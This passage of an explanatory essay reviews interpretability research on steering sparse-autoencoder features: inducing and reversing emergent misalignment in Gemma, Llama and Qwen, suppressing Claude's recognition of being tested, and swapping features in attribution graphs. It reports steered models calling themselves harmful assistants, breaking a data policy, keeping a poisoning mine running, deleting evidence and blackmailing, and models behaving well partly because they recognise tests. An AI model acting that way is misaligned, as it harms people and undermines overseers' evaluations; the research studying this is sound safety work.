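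The misalignment rate is the share of answers that a judge model rated both harmful and coherent, out of 30 answers to each of eight open-ended questions. The table compares the best feature in each model with the most effective fine-tuning.

| Model | Features selected | Features that induced misalignment | Highest rate from steering | Highest rate from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62.1% | 35.0% |
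| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16.3% | 26.7% |

The last column shows the highest of the rates that Vetter and colleagues list for the three subjects. Their summary gives lower maxima for Llama (22.9%) and Qwen (24.6%). By the summary's figures, steering slightly beats fine-tuning in Llama.

Gemma 3's best feature, "Harmful Jailbreak Persona", resembles OpenAI's toxic persona. Raising it made the model call itself a harmful assistant and propose cruel plans, although the model sometimes added that they were hypothetical. Steering with a single feature produced this behaviour at nearly twice the rate that fine-tuning did, so steering can evidently push a model further into a behaviour than the training it is meant to explain.

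To check that steering in general did not cause the misalignment, the researchers also steered each model with 50 random features from the same lists of features that had risen. In the three models with published averages, the highest misalignment rate for each random feature averaged between 0.06% and 0.20%, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the selected features. Choosing features by label therefore greatly improved the odds of finding one that caused misalignment, even though most of the selected features did not.

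The control also shows that a feature's rise in activation during training is a poor predictor of its steering effect. All the random features had become more active in the misaligned models, but almost none could produce misalignment when steered alone. Among the selected features, the size of the rise did not correlate with the effect of steering.

The features ranked differently when lowered in the misaligned models than when raised in the aligned ones. Lowering Gemma 2's strongest feature for inducing misalignment, "Prescriptive Gender Morality", did not consistently realign the fine-tuned models. Lowering another Gemma 2 feature, "Megalomaniacal Declarations", cut the misalignment rate to about 1% for all three subjects. Qwen's strongest feature also failed to realign the model across subjects. The researchers suggest that lowering a feature works best when the way it induces misalignment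 matches what causes misalignment in the fine-tuned model.

They could also realign models by raising features that the harmful training had suppressed:

- Llama's "Assistant role-claims" cut the rate after medical training from 22.9% to 1.7%.
- Qwen's "Safety consent warning" cut it from 20.7% to 2.5%.
- Gemma 2's "Polite uncertainty markers" cut it from 27.5% to 1.25%.

These effects are large, but they do not show that the models became malicious because they had lost their politeness or caution. Steering a model towards the language of a careful assistant could displace a malicious answer whatever its cause. Vetter and colleagues describe their random-feature control only for inducing misalignment, so it does not show how much of the realignment steering with other features would have produced.

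In another experiment, researchers fine-tuned models on the 1,000 web documents that activated each feature most strongly. The targeted feature became more active in 21 of 23 cases, but the models often produced text resembling web pages. Training on the raw documents did not induce coherent misalignment, so a modest rise in a persona feature's activity was evidently not enough to cause it. The format of the documents may be part of the reason, because instruction-response pairs that GPT-4o mini wrote from the same material did induce some misalignment, at rates of up to 10.8%.

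### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the recognition of tests

Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes how the company tested the model before release. Its white-box tests address the worry that a model may behave well in tests because it recognises them. One evaluation consists of 100 invented scenarios in which the model could do something wrong, such as deleting evidence, and probably get away with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never took the misaligned action, but it remarked in over 80% of the scenarios that it was being tested.

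If the model behaves well because it recognises the test, suppressing that recognition should make it remark on being tested less often and misbehave more often. Anthropic presents the experiment as a way to find out whether unspoken recognition affects behaviour, and does not report a prediction of how much behaviour would change. The researchers adjusted the steering strength by hand, aiming for the largest visible effect that did not seriously damage the text.

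The researchers steered the model away from 14 directions, one at a time, at every token. Ten were SAE features. Four of these had become more active on misalignment tests during training, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Rationalism and AI safety". The researchers found the other six by less systematic means, including one labelled "Living in a simulation or dream". The remaining four directions were contrastive vectors, difference-in-means directions built from a single pair of prompts, such as a statement that a scenario is real and another that it is fictional.

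| Evaluation | Prompts | Unsteered answers that mention a test | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, steered | Claude Sonnet 4, unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented scenarios | 100 | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, by direction | about 11% |
| Research sabotage | 50 | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | – | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

On the invented scenarios, every direction made remarks about testing significantly rarer, as expected. Only some directions increased misconduct, usually to between 1% and 5% and at most to 8% or 9%. These figures cover both SAE features and contrastive vectors, so the highest rates may not come from an SAE feature.

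Anthropic also steered with ten random SAE features at the same strength. They produced no misaligned actions in 1,000 runs (100 scenarios for each feature). A rate of 8% is therefore very unlikely to come from steering strength alone, although one misaligned action in 100 runs would be weak evidence that a particular direction caused it. Steering with the random features also made the model somewhat less likely to remark on testing, so part of the drop in such remarks comes from steering itself.

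Steering the model to mention testing less did not always make it misbehave more. In the financial crimes evaluation, some directions made remarks about testing even rarer, but the model never misbehaved. In the invented scenarios, some directions stopped the model from mentioning the test but did not change what it did. So the features that affect whether the model mentions a test may differ from those that affect how it acts. An earlier version of the model responded more strongly to the same steering, and with some directions it misbehaved more often than Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic infers that the later training improved the model's conduct partly in ways that do not depend on recognising tests.

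The researchers then steered the model more weakly in longer conversations, in which another model acted as an auditor and tried to draw out bad behaviour. Lowering the feature "Fake or suspicious content" increased several kinds of concerning behaviour more than the random features did. In one scenario, Claude trained a model on user data marked "DO NOT USE", while writing that this broke the data policy. In another, it kept a mine running after learning that the runoff was poisoning people downstream. In most of the added misconduct, Claude went along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios, and it did not begin to pursue harmful goals of its own.

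This result supports the idea that the feature helps the model behave well, though perhaps not by helping it recognise tests. A model that responds less to signs of fakery or suspicion might also become less wary of suspicious instructions, whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Anthropic considers the related possibility that its directions mix recognition of tests with ethical behaviour, but thinks this less likely because neither the feature labels nor the paired prompts refer to good or bad conduct. However, a feature often has effects that its label doesn't describe. Anthropic also suggests that steering may simply have degraded the model's reasoning in the scenario where it deleted incriminating files, an example that came from a contrastive vector.

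### A weaker result in Claude Opus 4.5

In November 2025, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reported a second round of these tests. This time, the earlier findings gave reason to expect that steering would again make remarks about testing rarer and moderately increase misconduct. The researchers again used both SAE features and contrastive vectors, at the middle layer, with a push of 0.25 times the average activation length, which they found was roughly the strongest push that kept strange outputs at a negligible level.

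In the conversations with an auditor model, the steered model usually mentioned testing less often, and its misaligned behaviour rose modestly. Random SAE features had similar but weaker effects, so some of the increase probably came from steering itself. The steered model committed slightly more of the mild lapses it already showed, but no new, extreme kinds of misconduct.

The other evaluations fitted the expectation less well. Steering did not change the results for research sabotage or for a scenario about framing someone for crimes. Blackmail became slightly more common with some directions but not with random features, the only one of these results that matched the expectation. On tests of deception and flattery, some directions made the model behave worse and others better, and random features sometimes changed the scores by as much. Steering also made no significant difference on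 a test of biology knowledge used to check whether the model was hiding its abilities because it recognised an evaluation.

Anthropic infers that recognising tests affects the behaviour of Opus 4.5 less than that of Sonnet 4.5. The inference is plausible, but it assumes that the chosen directions capture recognition equally well in both models. If Opus 4.5 recognises tests through features that nobody steered, the experiment would show the same weak effect. Anthropic acknowledges that the directions and evaluations differed between the two system cards, so the results are not directly comparable.

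The researchers changed their method a few months later. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) reports steering with contrastive vectors only, so its results provide no evidence about whether SAE features drive the model's response to tests.

### Swapping features in a traced chain

In the experiments on personas and tests, researchers steer with a feature and count how often a broad kind of behaviour occurs. Tracing how features affect one another within a single prompt allows a more exact prediction. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

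The features in an attribution graph can come from transcoders, which are relatives of SAEs. An SAE learns to rebuild its own input, whereas a transcoder learns to predict the output of one of the model's blocks of neurons from that block's input, using a few active features. Researchers can then replace these blocks with transcoders and trace which features contribute to which others. *Understanding LLMs*, an explainer posted on a forum, describes the resulting graph as the sub-network of features that together produce a particular output.

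One graph shows how the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". If the Texas features are an intermediate step, replacing them with California features should change the answer to "Sacramento", and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that it did. This is much stronger evidence than just any change in the answer, which could have resulted from damage to the model.

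A second prediction concerns a rhyming couplet whose first line ends with "grab it" and whose second line, written by the model, ends with "rabbit". The features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. If the model plans its rhyme there, changing the planned word should change the whole line. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted a feature for "green" instead, it wrote a line that made sense and ended in "green", which does not rhyme. The earlier words also changed to suit the new ending, as expected if the model plans ahead.

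In both cases the researchers formed the hypothesis from the graph before intervening, although they did not register their predictions in advance. The swaps also replaced something the model was using on that prompt, whereas most steering adds a feature that would have been inactive. The swaps are therefore better evidence about how the model normally reaches its answer, at least on the prompts tested.

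Lindsey and colleagues report several limits to their graphs, which gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are examples of success. The graphs describe a substitute model built from transcoders, and this model may reach the same answer as the original by a different route. They also leave out how the model selects which earlier tokens to draw information from. The Dallas graph contains a direct route from Dallas to Austin as well as the one through Texas, so showing that one route works does not rule out another.

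### From a possible cause to the usual one

Raising a feature can show that it is able to cause a behaviour, but the behaviour may usually have another cause. Lowering the feature in a model that already shows the behaviour is a closer test, though this can also block the behaviour by interfering with a later step that many causes share.

How well steering supports a feature as the explanation for a change in behaviour depends on the size of the increase used. Suppose fine-tuning raises a feature's average activation from 0 to 2 and the share of malicious answers from 0% to 30%. If raising the feature by 2 in the original model makes 25% of its answers malicious, the feature could account for most of the change. If raising it by 2 makes only 1% malicious, and reaching 30% takes an increase of 20, the feature can cause the behaviour but is unlikely by itself to explain much of the fine-tuning's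 effect.

Both persona studies instead looked for strong effects within a limit on incoherence. Wang and colleagues used the highest steering strength that stayed within the limit, and Vetter and colleagues used the strength that produced the most misalignment. These choices make sense for finding out what a feature can do, but they are likely to overstate how much it ordinarily does. This may explain why the Gemma 3 feature's rate was 62%, compared with 35% after fine-tuning.

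Another approach is to leave the model unsteered and check whether the feature's activation varies with the behaviour. Anthropic did this for the four test-related features whose activation had risen during the training of Sonnet 4.5. Too few of the final model's answers left out any mention of a test, so the researchers used an earlier version and sampled ten answers to each of the 100 invented scenarios. They measured how well the features' activations separated different kinds of answer.

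The features were modestly better than chance at separating answers that mentioned a test from those that did not. The mention itself could have caused this, since the activations covered the model's own words as well as the prompt. Among answers that did not mention a test, the features only weakly distinguished misaligned behaviour from good behaviour. Both relationships were weaker but still above chance when the researchers used activations on the prompt alone, which the answer cannot affect.

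Anthropic concludes that the features explain a small part of the variation in the model's conduct from one trial to the next. This is compatible with a clear effect when steering suppresses them, because a feature that is about equally active in every scenario could matter a great deal without explaining why the model behaves well in one and badly in another. Anthropic also points out that the "Fake or suspicious content" feature became more active during training and that suppressing it increased misconduct, which suggests that the increase in its activity partly explains why the model came to behave better on these tests. This evidence indicates the likely direction of the feature's influence, but not how much of the improvement it caused.
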